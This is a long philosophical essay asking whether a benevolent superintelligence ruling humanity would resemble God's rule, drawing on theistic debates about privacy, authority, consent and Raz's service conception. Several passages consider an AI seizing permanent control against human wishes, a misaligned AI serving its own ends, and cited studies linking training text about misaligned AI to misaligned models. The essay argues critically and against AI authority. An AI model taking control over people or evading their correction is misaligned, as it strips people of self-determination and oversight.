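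In *Christian Liberty*, the American philosopher Adams (1988) defends a different way of obeying God without losing one's freedom. He takes three terms from the theologian Paul Tillich. A person is autonomous if he is his own law, and heteronomous if he is subject to a law that is alien and superior to him. Under "theonomy", the law is still superior to him, but it is also his own innermost law, because God is the ground of his being. Adams thinks Christians should hope to become people who love what God loves and see for themselves why it matters.

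Adams bases this partly on the Gospel of John, where Jesus tells his disciples that he no longer calls them slaves, since a slave does not know what his master is doing. He calls them friends because he has told them everything he heard from his Father. Adams concludes that God's friends are more than tools, because they understand his projects and take part in them. God also leaves a good deal to their discretion. They have to weigh moral considerations against each other, and no mechanical rule can do this for them.

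Adams allows that Christians may not always understand what God asks of them. Children have to accept some rules just because an adult set them, and adults who are learning to live as Christians may have to accept some of God's rules in the same way. Perhaps nobody ever outgrows this completely. But Adams thinks believers should not accept blind obedience as a permanent condition.

Like Quinn, Adams denies that worship requires people to give up their autonomy, or at least any autonomy worth having. Quinn's believer keeps her own judgment and uses it to test God's commands, whereas Adams expects a believer's judgment to change until she sees things much as God does. Adams recognizes the worry that God might then just be making people like their situation. He writes that we are not free merely because we like what we have to do. Someone who had to follow arbitrary rules covering every detail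 of her life would not be free, even if she followed them gladly and out of gratitude.

Suppose that Mara comes to agree with the owner about everything. If he convinced her by explaining his reasons, she has learned something, but if he drugged her food, she has lost her freedom and cannot even resent it. The case is much harder to classify if he carefully chose what she read and whom she met. Adams says that the Holy Spirit works through people's own minds and hearts, and that nobody can neatly separate its contribution from theirs. He can accept this because he believes that God's law is already rooted in what people are. Mara has no such reason to think that the owner's values are already rooted in her.

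Adams (2016), in *Human Autonomy and Theological Ethics*, later argued more generally that the kinds of autonomy we have reason to want need not conflict with an ethics based on God. That seems right about moral autonomy. Mara can think for herself about right and wrong, particularly if the owner never gives her an order. If we still pity her, it must be for some reason other than a loss of moral autonomy.

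### Wishing that there were no God

In *The Last Word* (1997), the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that he disbelieved in God and also hoped that there was no God. He guessed that this "cosmic authority problem" was common, but did not explain why God's existence would be bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism* reports that philosophers often credit his brief remarks with starting the modern debate about whether God's existence would be a good thing.

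In a 2007 passage quoted in *On Preferring God's Non-Existence* (Kraay and Dragos, 2013), the journalist Christopher Hitchens described God's rule as a permanent "celestial despotism" that watches people continually, can convict them of thought-crime, and owns them even after they die. A year later, in a debate with his brother Peter, he called it a "celestial North Korea" and asked who but a slave would wish for it. The theologian Randal Rauser, in *He sees you when you're sleeping* (2018), rejects the talk of masters and slaves but agrees that God's existence would leave people without any privacy. He still thinks we should prefer God to exist because we have more to gain.

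The comparison with North Korea is persuasive largely because of things a perfectly good God would not do. North Korea's rulers have let their people go hungry and sent them to prison camps to stay in power. The comparison is harder to answer for believers who expect God to punish some people forever. But even without the cruelty and selfishness, we are left with something like Mara's estate, where a kind ruler watches everyone and nobody can leave. Hitchens evidently thought this would be bad too, though he didn't separate it from the cruelty and selfishness.

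In *Should We Want God to Exist?*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) gave the name "anti-theism" to the view that we should want God not to exist. He distinguished it from the view that God is bad, since an anti-theist can grant that God would be perfectly good and still think that people would be worse off in some ways if he existed. In the passage that Kraay and Dragos discuss, Kahane writes that people in a world with God are the subordinates of a moral superior who made them to play a part in his plan and knows their innermost thoughts. On his account, they are never truly alone, and they cannot be "equal members of a kingdom of ends that has no ruler". Kant's own kingdom of ends had a ruler, so Kahane is asking for more equality than Kant did.

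Klaas Kraay and Chris Dragos point out that an anti-theist might be claiming that God's existence would make things worse in certain respects or that it would make them worse overall, and might be talking about the world in general or only about his own life. This matters for P1 because believers who hold that God's rule takes nothing of value from people have to deny that it makes anyone's life worse in any respect, so their critics need to find only one real loss, even a small one.

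### Privacy, independence and equality

Privacy is the clearest example of something people might lose by living under God. In *If There is a Hole it is Not God-Shaped*, Kahane (2018) argues that if God exists, he necessarily knows everything we think and feel, and that having no privacy is bad in itself, so God's existence would make things worse in at least one way. Kahane mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's story of playing with matches in the bathroom as a child, feeling God's eyes on him, and becoming furious at God's "indiscretion". He also quotes the philosopher Colin McGinn, who would have liked religion to be true for the sake of immortality and cosmic justice, but finds something oppressive in the thought of a "suffocating presence" that judges his every thought.

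Whether Kahane is right depends on why privacy matters. We often want it to protect us from people who might mock us or use what they know against us, and a perfectly good God would do neither. But we seem to have other reasons for wanting it too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the idea that people come to trust each other partly by choosing what to reveal about themselves. Mara can never choose to tell the owner something he doesn't already know, and a believer can't tell God a secret, although many believers say they confide in him.

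Kraay and Dragos reply that restricting someone's privacy is not always bad, since parents rightly restrict their children's. They add that privacy lets people do terrible things in secret as well as good ones. In Davis's dialogue *On Preferring that God Not Exist (or that God Exist)* (2014), William compares God to someone peeping through his windows. His friend Jill calls this absurd, though she accepts that nobody can keep secrets from God. Jill is right that God is no voyeur, but Kahane's objection does not depend on God being one. He thinks people want part of their lives closed even to those who love them. The comparison with children partly supports him, since good parents give their children more privacy as they get older.

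Some philosophers have argued that God might stay hidden partly so people can feel alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this argument by Kirk Lougheed, which assumes that the experience of a good is worth as much as the good itself. If so, the owner could give Mara her privacy back by hiding his cameras and letting her believe he had taken them down. Most people would think he had deceived her as well as watched her. Lougheed's assumption therefore looks doubtful, at least for privacy.

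The complaint that living under God takes away our independence is weaker. Even if we do not depend on God for our existence, we depended on our parents to be born, and we depend on the sun and the air to stay alive. Kraay and Dragos doubt that any being who might not have existed could be fully independent, and cannot think of anything a person could do to become more independent. Mara depends on the owner in a more ordinary way. She might learn to grow her own food if he let her, and she would probably be proud of it.

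Kahane's complaint about equality is harder to assess. Kraay and Dragos answer that there is often nothing wrong with being a subordinate, as children are to their parents and citizens are to the law. But children grow up, and citizens in a democracy can vote to change the law, so neither is a good model for someone who must always remain a subordinate. Adams's idea of friendship with God is a better model, since friends understand what they are doing together, though even God's friends cannot overrule him. A believer might say that she cannot feel demeaned by ranking below God, because nobody could be his equal. That answer is reasonable if inferiority hurts because of the thought that things might have been otherwise.

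A related worry is about dignity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who have a child merely so that the child can become a musician or help on the farm. Such parents seem to treat the child as a means to their ends, and perhaps God does the same if he creates people to serve his purposes. Many believers would reject this view of his purposes. The Second Vatican Council, for instance, taught in 1965 that human beings are the only creatures on earth that God wanted for their own sake. If that is true, God is more like a parent who wants a child to love.

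### Whether God would make up for the losses

Believers can also grant that people lose something under God's rule and argue that he makes up for it. Kraay and Dragos rely on a principle that many philosophers accept when they discuss why God permits suffering, which is that God would allow something bad only if there was no other way to secure a sufficiently great good or prevent something sufficiently bad. If the loss of privacy is bad, then God must have a good enough reason for allowing it. Kraay and Dragos call this a "judo move", because the worse the anti-theist says the loss is, the greater the good that God must be securing by it. They conclude that God's existence could not make the world far worse overall.

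In a later paper, Kahane, in *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, answers that this argument compares the wrong things. God does not decide to know our thoughts, because he cannot help knowing everything. He can decide only whether to create us. Kahane illustrates the point with invented numbers for how good each possibility would be:

| | Rational beings exist | Rational beings do not exist |
|---|---|---|
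| **God exists** | 10 | 5 |
| **God does not exist** | 14 | 1 |

If God exists, he does well to create rational beings, because the world is better with them than without them, even though they will have no privacy from him. The world would have been better still if the same beings had existed without God, but he could not have brought that about. His choice is therefore beyond criticism, even though his existence makes things worse. Kahane compares God to a couple who have a child knowing that her life will involve some hardship. They do nothing wrong, and they do not owe her compensation merely because we can imagine her living without hardship.

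The numbers show only that we can't tell from the definition of God whether his existence would make things worse. We also have to ask how much privacy and equality are worth compared with what God might give us. Kraay and Dragos think that he would give us a great deal, including relationships with him and the good of worship, and Kahane accepts that God's existence may well make the world better on the whole. Kahane is less willing to concede that it would be better for each of us. He also does not think that heaven would cancel the losses, because people's subordination to God would go on forever, unlike even the most terrible suffering in this life.

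Kahane has also suggested that God's existence could deprive some people's lives of meaning, if they had built their lives around independence and privacy. Kraay and Dragos reply that people often pursue impossible goals without living meaningless lives. Thomas Hobbes, for example, spent years on a mathematical proof that could never have worked, but he had plenty of other interests. Penner, in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, develops Kahane's suggestion at length but ends by rejecting it, partly because people are often wrong about what will make their lives meaningful. That is a fair warning to anyone who feels sure she could not bear to live under God, but Mara's owner might give her the same warning if she asked to leave.

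### Which complaints apply to any ruler

Some of these complaints make sense only if the ruler is God. The complaint about independence is one, since people do not owe their existence to any other ruler and rarely think that a government made them for its own purposes. Rachels's argument concerns a being whom people worship and to whom they owe unlimited obedience. A human king or a superintelligence might ask for such obedience, but people could refuse it and still recognise either as their ruler. They could not do that with God if Rachels is right about what the title "God" means.

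People lose privacy under any ruler who knows enough about them, and the loss may be worse when the ruler is not God. Kahane stresses that God does nothing to invade our privacy, because he simply is all-knowing. Mara's owner had to install cameras, and he could turn them off at any time. A superintelligence that monitored everyone would also have to act to get its information, and it could stop. A believer who doesn't mind God's knowledge of her can therefore consistently object to being monitored by someone else.

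Similarly, if God sustains everything that exists, he isn't confining people by keeping them from a life elsewhere, because there is nowhere outside his rule. Mara, by contrast, might have had a life beyond the estate, where she might have voted or helped to run a town. An AI that took permanent control of humanity would deprive people of self-determination they already had, whereas nobody ever had independence from God to lose.

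We would not be the equals of any ruler far above us in knowledge and power, whether or not that ruler was God. Some believers would accept this inequality more easily from God than from anyone else. Kahane would presumably consider it bad in either case, although it might be smaller under a ruler with human limits.

The benefits of God's rule may carry over more easily than these costs. Kahane thinks that immortality and cosmic justice do not require a God, and that even a loving relationship with a supreme being would require only someone "immensely powerful, knowledgeable and nice". This sounds like a benevolent superintelligence. But the knowledge and power that would let such a being look after everyone would also let it watch and control everyone, so people might get most of the losses along with the benefits. To avoid the losses, people would need to get the same benefits from something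 that did not rule them. Kahane's example is karma, which could reward and punish people justly without anyone judging them.

Believers can also know that the bargain is a good one in a way that Mara cannot. If God is perfectly good and all-powerful, a believer can trust that he has a sufficient reason for whatever he allows, even if she cannot think of it. Mara cannot infer this about the owner from his kindness so far. Kraay and Dragos's judo move works, if at all, only for a ruler who is perfect by definition.

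### How far P1 stands

P1 is true of many believers. The poet of Psalm 139 begins in something like McGinn's mood, asking where he could flee from God's presence and finding that God would be there even in the depths. He ends by asking God to search him and know his heart. Someone who prays like this does not see her lack of privacy from God as a loss. Adams's friends of God would not count obedience as a loss either, once they had come to want what God wants.

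Other believers agree with Rauser that people do lose something and that God is worth the loss. P1 is not true of them, and C1 does not follow from their views. A defender of the argument could try a weaker premise, that people lose something by permanent subordination but that it can be worth the loss. The defender would then have to show that an AI could offer enough in return. These believers expect eternal life and the love of the being who made them, among other things, in return for their privacy. An AI might offer good health, safety and a much longer life, which is a lot, but they could reasonably think it was not enough.

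Kahane and Hitchens go further and argue that we would lose something even under a perfect ruler. They seem to be right about privacy, at least for people who value it for its own sake, and the complaint about equality also has some force. But this does not show that the psalmist is mistaken. A husband and wife may tell each other everything and feel no loss, although either would be horrified if a neighbour knew half as much. People may value privacy from nearly everyone and still make exceptions, and a believer who makes one for God does not have to make one for the owner of Mara's estate.

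## What gives God a right to rule, and whether an AI could have it

Suppose the owner of the estate where Mara lives tells her to stop seeing a friend. She might obey because he would otherwise lock her in her room, or because he is nearly always right about people. Neither reason requires him to have authority, which is a right to direct others that gives them a duty to obey. If he had authority over her friendships, his order would itself be a reason to stop, and she would wrong him by continuing to see the friend.

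Many believers think God has a right of this kind over everyone, which may be why they don't feel that his rule takes anything from them. A stranger who moved into a woman's house and ran it well would still wrong her, because he had no right to run it. Believers could therefore count a right to rule among the relevant qualities in P2. P3 would then be true only if an AI could have such a right, which depends on what gives God his.

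Power alone does not seem to give God a right to rule. Hadsell (2024), in *Divine authority as divine parenthood*, gives the example of a school bully who demands lunch money. The victim has a good reason to pay, because he wants to avoid a beating, but the demand gives him no duty to pay. Pope Leo XIV has similarly denied that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. Most defenders of God's authority appeal instead to what he has made, what he has given, how good he is, what people have agreed to, or how much he knows.

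### Creation and ownership

The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) that people may not destroy themselves or harm one another, because they are all "the workmanship of one omnipotent, and infinitely wise maker". In Locke's view, they are God's property, sent into the world on his business. Locke also thought that a farmer comes to own a field by working on it. If so, God has a far better claim to people than the farmer has to the field, since he made them and everything else from nothing.

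Locke used this argument to limit human rulers. He argued that God made people equals, so nobody is naturally anyone else's master unless God plainly appoints him. An AI could not claim to own people as their maker, because people made it. If making something gives the maker rights over it, then people have rights over the AI.

A superintelligence could one day design embryos and raise the children, who would then owe their existence partly to it. Defenders of absolute monarchy argued that fathers have a right to rule their children because they gave them life. Locke replied that God gives life, and that a father does not know how to put together the parts of a child's body. A superintelligence might know how, so only Locke's point that God gives life would count against its claim to rule the children it designed.

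But ownership may not give even God authority. Hadsell points out that if people are God's property, then nobody may take them from him or stop him from doing as he likes with them. It does not follow that they have a duty to obey him, just as sheep do not wrong their owner by wandering off.

Hadsell thinks God has authority because he is our parent. He argues that parents bring a needy person into the world without asking, so they have a duty to care for their child and have a relationship with her. They could not do this without some authority over meals, bedtimes and visits to the doctor. God also causes people to exist, so he too has a duty to have a relationship with them. But he is holy and they are not, and Hadsell doubts that he could make them holy all at once without overriding their wills. God has to train them by giving them commands and holding them to account, and he needs authority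 to do that. Hadsell adds that this authority covers only commands that help to make people holy, so God could never rightfully order anything vile.

An AI that had no part in causing people to exist would not have a parent's duties to them, or the authority that comes with those duties. If anything, Hadsell's principle suggests that an AI's makers would owe it a parent's care, if it could need such care.

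Swan (2026), in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, objects that most of us are no longer children. Parents may plead with an adult daughter not to waste her savings, but they can no longer order her home by 9 p.m. Hadsell had expected this objection, and answers that a parent's task can last for the child's whole life, as God's task of making people holy certainly does. Swan replies that Hadsell has confused lasting concern for someone with lasting authority over them.

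Swan seems right about human parents. Hadsell could reply that nobody is ever grown up compared with God, but that would be risky for a believer, because a superintelligence might be as far above adults as adults are above small children. If a large enough gap in ability made adults count as children, they would need care, and the AI could offer it. Swan's answer is safer because it depends on what adults can do, not on how they compare with their ruler. It would also apply to children whom an AI had designed and brought up. The AI would need authority over them while they were young, but would lose it as they grew up.

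### Gratitude

The philosopher C. Stephen Evans, who defends God's authority, has suggested that people owe God an unlimited debt of gratitude, since every good thing they have comes from him. Nobody would owe an AI that much, but people might still owe a great deal to an AI that had cured cancer and ended famine for their sake.

Hadsell takes his answer to Evans from the philosopher Mark Murphy. If a friend saves my life, gratitude might require me to give her my baseball card collection. If I keep the cards, I am ungrateful, but they are still mine until I hand them over. In the same way, gratitude might give people a strong reason to submit to God's authority, but they would not be under it until they submitted.

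Gratitude may not even require obedience. Murphy thinks people who receive a free gift should be willing to do something for the giver in return. They cannot benefit God, who needs nothing, but they can give him their obedience, which he could not otherwise have. Dodsworth (2011), in *Understanding Divine Authority*, doubts that gifts create debts of this kind. If he helps an overworked friend move house, he does it to relieve her and does not want her to feel she must repay him. He thinks her gratitude is enough.

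Murphy's argument would be even weaker for an AI, because an AI might need electricity, repairs or legal protection, and people could repay it with those. A village whose doctor has stopped a cholera outbreak may owe her thanks and perhaps a pension, but nobody thinks this entitles her to choose the villagers' jobs. The villagers might also reasonably feel less grateful if she had locked up the mayor before stopping the outbreak.

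### Murphy on what God's perfection does not give him

In *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), Murphy thinks God's perfection supports only the "compliance thesis", that people always have decisive reason to do what God tells them. Believers often suppose that God's perfection also gives him authority over everyone. Murphy calls the belief that everyone must obey God if he exists the "authority thesis", and argues that none of the usual arguments support it.

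Theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, is easy to confuse with practical authority, which creates reasons to act. An honest guide with a perfect map has theoretical authority. If he tells a walker that she must turn left to reach the village, she would be foolish to turn right, but he has only told her where the village already was. Murphy's example of practical authority is a small community whose members have all agreed to obey a council on public matters. When the council tells them to drive on the right, its decree becomes part of their reason for doing so.

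God's knowledge and goodness make him a perfect guide, but Murphy thinks this alone does not give God's commands the force of the council's decree. The philosophers David Baggett and Jerry Walls argue that nobody could have good grounds for doubting a perfect being's authority. Hadsell sides with Murphy. He thinks Baggett and Walls have shown that people ought to accept God as an authority, but not that God already is one.

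Murphy concludes that "we humans are not born under God's authority". A person comes under it by submitting to God, much as a recruit comes under a sergeant's authority by joining the army. Murphy thinks everyone should submit, because God is the best possible judge of what to do, people owe him gratitude, and he could coordinate their actions better than any government could. Someone who refuses is deeply unreasonable but not disobedient, since she does not yet have a duty to obey him.

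Critics have attacked both parts of this view. Hadsell finds it strange that God could have no authority over a large number of people. Swan disagrees, pointing out that the Bible's dietary laws applied only to the Israelites.

For Murphy, to submit is to decide to let someone else settle how one will act on a vague principle, as when a husband lets his wife decide how much is too much to drink. Dodsworth objects that this kind of submission would not give God the right to hold people to account, which most believers think he has. Dodsworth imagines deciding to dress however the weather presenter suggests, then ignoring her when she recommends a parka on a muggy summer day. Anyone could point out that he was being inconsistent, but the presenter has no special right to complain or to punish him. Dodsworth also finds Murphy's reasons for submitting too weak. A car owner does well to heed his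 mechanic, but he can do that without submitting to the mechanic's will. Dodsworth thinks love is a better reason, because a Christian who already loves God would betray that love if she refused to trust him with her decisions.

Evans, by contrast, holds that people have obligations to God whether or not they submit to him or love him. According to *Divine Authority*, a review of his work in First Things, he thinks all people stand in a social relation to God simply because they are his creatures, and that moral obligations come from this relation.

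If Murphy is right, an AI's superior mind gives it even less claim to rule than God's perfection gives God. The AI would have no authority over anyone who had not submitted to it, and unlike God's, its directions could be wrong. The arguments of Murphy's critics would not give an AI much more claim to rule. Evans and Hadsell trace God's authority to his having made us, which no AI did. Dodsworth's argument works only for someone who already loves the ruler and knows that the ruler loves her. Many people might come to rely on an AI as they rely on the weather presenter, but they would not wrong it by ignoring its advice, even after asking it what to eat every day for ten years.

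Believers who still think that perfection alone gives God authority could reasonably deny that lesser goodness gives anyone a smaller share of it. If people had a right to rule in proportion to their goodness, the kindest person in any village would have some right to give the others orders.

### Consent and covenant

On Murphy's view, an AI could get authority in the same way as God, if people submitted to it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), thought that the first governments must have had the consent of the governed, because people are so nearly equal in strength, and even in intelligence, that nobody could have forced the rest to obey him. A superintelligence would not need people's consent to gain power, but it might still have no right to rule without it.

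In the same essay, Hume doubted that people who stay in a country thereby agree to its government. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language has nowhere to go. Hume compared him to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who could escape the captain's rule only by jumping into the sea. If an AI permanently ruled the whole world, nobody could leave. People might come to like its rule, and might even say that they accepted it, but their staying would not be evidence that they had agreed to it.

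Swan thinks God's authority comes from consent that people could have withheld. He notes that in Exodus God proposes a covenant and the Israelites agree to it twice, first when Moses brings them the offer and again after he reads them the laws. Swan thinks they were free to refuse, but the rabbis who described God holding a mountain over them did not. The Israelites and their descendants renewed the covenant on the plains of Moab, under Joshua, when Saul became king, and after the exile, and they were to hear all of it again every seventh year. Swan also stresses that a covenant consists of general rules that people can consider in advance, whereas a parent can tell one daughter to do her homework at the kitchen table without requiring the same of her sister.

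The Bible supports Swan's view of later generations less than he suggests. On the plains of Moab, Moses says that God is also making the covenant with those who are not there that day, which many Jews have understood to mean the Israelites' descendants. If so, the Israelites could bind people who had not yet been born, and the later renewals only reminded those people of a duty they already had.

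Which of these models is right for an AI would matter a great deal. Suppose that every adult alive in 2040 voted freely to put an AI in charge forever. By Swan's standard, their grandchildren would have to be asked again, and the AI could not really ask them if they had no way to remove it. By the other standard, the grandchildren would have no grounds for complaint. Believers who accept that other standard for the covenant usually think that God had a special claim on Israel because he had brought it out of Egypt, and that the covenant was a gift. They need not think that any generation may give up its descendants' freedom to whatever ruler it chooses.

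So people could give an AI authority by consent, but only if they knew what they were agreeing to and could have refused. If Swan is right, later generations would need the same choice, and the AI's rule could not be permanent in the way P1 describes. His account explains God's right to give commands, but not God's right to govern events, which God does without asking anyone. A believer who wants to defend that second right probably has to base it on God's having created the world.

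### Superior knowledge and the service conception

Hume himself concluded that people should obey governments mainly because society could not survive otherwise. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1939–2022) developed a more precise account of how a ruler's usefulness could give it authority. He called this account the "service conception", because it treats authorities as serving the people they direct, and he revised it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, describes it as the most influential theory of legitimate authority, and finds at least three conditions in it:

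1. People act better by the reasons they already have if they try to follow the authority's directions than if they do not. Raz calls this "normal justification".
2. The matter is one in which it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. This is the "independence condition".
3. The authority reaches its directions by trying to weigh the reasons that already apply to the people it directs. This is the "dependence thesis".

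Raz also thought that an authority's direction should replace people's own weighing of the reasons, not just add to it. To see why, suppose (with invented numbers) that a doctor has 1,000 patients who each need either a high or a low dose of a drug. On her own she would choose correctly 70% of the time, and an AI adviser would do so 99% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 304 patients, and the AI will be right about 297 of them. If the doctor always followed the AI, she would get 990 doses right. If she overruled it in half of their disagreements, picked at random, she would get only about 845 right. She does best to stop weighing the cases herself, unless she can tell which seven of the disagreements the AI is wrong about.

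Now suppose the same AI is equally good at telling her whom to marry, or at telling her people how to govern themselves. To compare the three cases, suppose a right answer is worth 100 points, a wrong answer is worth none, and deciding for oneself adds some points. These numbers are also invented.

| Matter | Value of deciding oneself | Follow the AI | Decide oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | 0 | 99 | 70 |
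| Whom to marry | 50 | 99 | 120 |
| How a people governs itself | 40 | 99 | 110 |

The doctor loses nothing by letting the AI choose the dose, because patients don't want a doctor to express herself through their prescriptions. But she should choose her own husband, even if she is more likely than the AI to choose badly. Choosing for herself and letting the AI choose are equally good if deciding for oneself is worth 29 points. With a perfect adviser, this break-even value would rise only to 30. So once an adviser is very good, making it more intelligent hardly strengthens its claim to decide, and if people value making a decision themselves at more than 30 points, no adviser could be intelligent enough to justify taking it from them.

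The table measures autonomy in points, which Raz did not do, and it makes choosing a spouse look too much like choosing a dose. Kirby explains that Raz thought people partly create what is valuable in their lives by committing to particular people and projects. There may be no right answer about whom the doctor should marry until she has made a choice and begun to live by it. The same may be true of a people deciding what kind of country to be.

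A defender of AI rule could reply that 40 points is too many for politics, because one vote among millions gives a person much less control over her country than she has over her marriage, and bad governments kill people. Someone who valued collective self-government at only 20 points would get 90 in the last column and conclude that the AI should rule. This is a serious reply, and we can't settle it with these numbers. But a third option is to ask the AI for advice and then decide. If the doctor's people did this and got the right answer 95% of the time, they would score 95 for that and keep most of the 40 points for deciding. To justify giving the AI authority as well, its defender has to show that people would ignore good advice, and that the resulting harm would outweigh what they would lose by being unable to refuse it.

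Sometimes he could show this. If one country ignored an AI's warning about a new virus, people elsewhere might die, so binding quarantine rules could be worth having. Raz's test allows for this, because an authority can be legitimate on some subjects and for some people but not others. A pharmacologist, for example, may have no duty to follow a directive that binds the rest of us. But somebody has to decide which matters to hand over, and if the AI decided that too, the independence condition would protect nobody.

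Even on questions of dosage, Raz's third condition would exclude some AIs. Suppose a misaligned AI prescribed the right dose 99% of the time because it wanted healthy workers for its factories. The patients would do well as long as it needed them, but its directions would not come from an attempt to weigh their own reasons. By Raz's standard, the AI would be useful but would not have authority.

Raz later wrote that people must also be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they would benefit from following it only by luck. Placani (2021) doubts that people can usually know this. They could check advice about doses by counting how many patients recovered, but a society that adopted an AI's constitution could not rerun its history without that constitution. Kirby finds Raz inconsistent on whether subjects must actually believe that an authority meets the conditions.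 If they must, an AI would have no authority over people who reasonably distrusted it. Otherwise, a wise government could have authority over citizens who thought it a fraud, which fits badly with Raz's claim that people who follow an authority still rely on their own judgment.

Other critics reject the whole approach. Himma's main complaint is the title of his paper, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. The philosopher Stephen Darwall makes a similar point about a personal trainer who would transform my life if I did as he said. I may be silly to ignore him, but I do not wrong him by doing so. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test is inadequate for political authorities in particular. One reason someone might agree is that if two governments passed equally good laws, one after an election and the other after a coup, most people would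 think that only the first had a right to pass them.

Murphy would presumably agree with Darwall about the trainer, since he thinks that even God's perfect knowledge gives people only a reason to submit. If they are right, an AI's knowledge makes it a superb adviser but doesn't give it a right to rule. Raz's view leaves more room for an AI to have authority, but it also limits God in a way some believers would reject. Under the independence condition, God would have no right to make some decisions for people, even though he would always be right. Calvin would have found this outrageous. It would trouble Adams less, since he thinks God leaves a good deal to his friends' discretion. Murphy thinks God limits his commands because he knows how good it is for people to run their own lives.

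### Which grounds an AI could share with God

| Ground | God | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Made people and keeps them in being | People made it |
| Gratitude | Gave people everything they have | May deserve thanks for particular benefits |
| Moral perfection | Never commands anything wrong | At best very good, and fallible |
| Consent | Some people have made a covenant with him | Possible, if people could refuse |
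| Knowledge | Knows everything | Knows far more than people about many things |

A believer who thinks God has a right to rule because he made us can accept P2 and reject P3, since no AI could have made everyone. Gratitude and moral perfection also do little to support AI rule, since it is doubtful that they give even God authority over people who have not yet submitted to him.

Consent and knowledge are the two grounds for authority that an AI could have. Consent does not require a godlike ruler. People also consent to the authority of mayors and football referees, and they normally keep the power to replace them. A superintelligence would most resemble God in its knowledge, and if Raz is right, a believer who obeys God because he knows best should also follow a good enough AI about drug doses. She need not follow it about marriage or the constitution unless she thinks God's knowledge would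 give him authority over those too, regardless of people's interest in deciding for themselves. If she does, she has rejected Raz's independence condition and needs some other reason to deny an AI the same authority.

Raz's conditions do not depend on how an authority came to power. An AI that had seized control could therefore still have authority over drug doses, and a patient who refused its prescription out of resentment might be making a mistake. But the AI would also have taken over decisions that people had good reason to make for themselves, and its greater knowledge would not give it the right to make those.

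## Trusting God and trusting an AI

The story of Mara assumes that the estate's owner is kind. In real life she would have to judge his kindness from his actions, and she could be wrong. P3 requires that a superintelligence could be good in whatever way matters to believers when they accept God's rule. P4 requires that an AI that took control against human wishes would probably be good in that way.

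### Necessary and contingent goodness

Notre Dame's *Essential goodness, omnipotence, & God's freedom* distinguishes a thing's essential properties, which it could not have lacked, from its accidental properties, which it has but might have lacked. A triangle on a blackboard has three sides essentially and is white accidentally. In classical theism, the traditional view of God as a perfect being on whom everything else depends, God is good essentially. Aquinas held that God cannot will anything evil, and the Westminster Confession, a seventeenth-century statement of Reformed belief, denies that he could ever approve of sin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom*, some philosophers go further and hold that God's perfect goodness or rationality determines what he does.

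A believer who accepts this does not have to infer God's goodness from what he has done. She may be wrong that God exists, but if he does, he must be good.

An AI's goodness would be accidental, because it would depend on how people had trained it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a "model spec", which sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. Two models that had read about different specs could then go through identical alignment training and end up with different values. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied how much text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI their models read at the start of training, and found that reading about misaligned AI helped make models misaligned.

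Developers cannot yet rely on such effects. When OpenAI's researchers used the same documents about misaligned AI, the damage tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Their paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, also reports that documents about aligned AI made no substantial difference on more realistic tests.

We trust our friends even though their goodness is accidental too, but we can drop a friend who turns nasty, which we couldn't do with a permanent ruler. Suppose there were a 0.1% chance each year that the AI's goals would go wrong, perhaps through a faulty update. The chance that it was still benevolent would be about 90% after a century and 37% after a thousand years. An AI might protect its goals much better than that, but it would then also preserve any flaw they had at the start.

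A believer can therefore reasonably count necessary goodness among the relevant qualities in P2, since it affects whether God's subjects are safe. If she does, P3 is false, because no training could produce a being that had to be good. If she requires only that God cares for people and always will, P3 could still be true, since an AI could in principle do the same. She would still need some way to tell such an AI from one that only seemed to care.

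### The Euthyphro dilemma with AI in God's place

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Philosophers now usually ask the question about God and goodness. If things are good only because God chooses them, cruelty would have been good if he had chosen it, and calling him good means very little. If he chooses things because they are good, goodness is a standard independent of him. Many believers consider this a false choice because they think God and goodness are inseparable, so he neither invents the standard nor follows one outside himself.

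In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* (2026), the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick applies a dilemma about God to AI. He asks whether things would be good because an AI chose them, or whether the AI would choose them because they were good. He finds that this is not a real dilemma for AI. A believer can answer that God and goodness are not separate, but AI and goodness plainly are. Nothing would become good just because an AI chose it, and we can easily imagine an AI choosing something bad. Kaebnick also sees no reason to assume that an AI would choose what is good.

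Kaebnick was replying partly to a founder of AGI House, a group home for AI developers, who thinks that AI displaces God. People who say that AI is coming whatever we do may simply be resigned to it, and might conclude that we should flee. But if they add that we should celebrate whatever AI does, they come close to saying that its choices are good because it makes them. Kaebnick warns that such blind acceptance is dangerous.

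He is right that an AI could not make things good by choosing them, but he passes quickly over whether it might be good at finding out what is good. A decent calculator's answers are nearly always correct, even though displaying them is not what makes them correct. If God is good because he meets an independent standard, an AI might meet the same standard, at least roughly. Believers who think God *is* the standard have more room to resist P3. But most of them also think that people can be good by resembling God, so they would have to explain why an AI could not.

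We trust calculators because we can do some of the sums ourselves. Similarly, to check whether a ruler is good, people need some judgments about good and bad that they did not get from the ruler, and they have to be willing to use those judgments when the ruler does something that looks terrible.

### When a ruler may have reasons nobody can see

The problem of evil is one of the oldest and best-known arguments against God's existence. In one version, the philosopher William Rowe imagined a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. Rowe argued that an all-powerful and perfectly good God would allow this only if some greater good required it. Nobody can think of such a good, so there probably isn't one, and this God probably doesn't exist.

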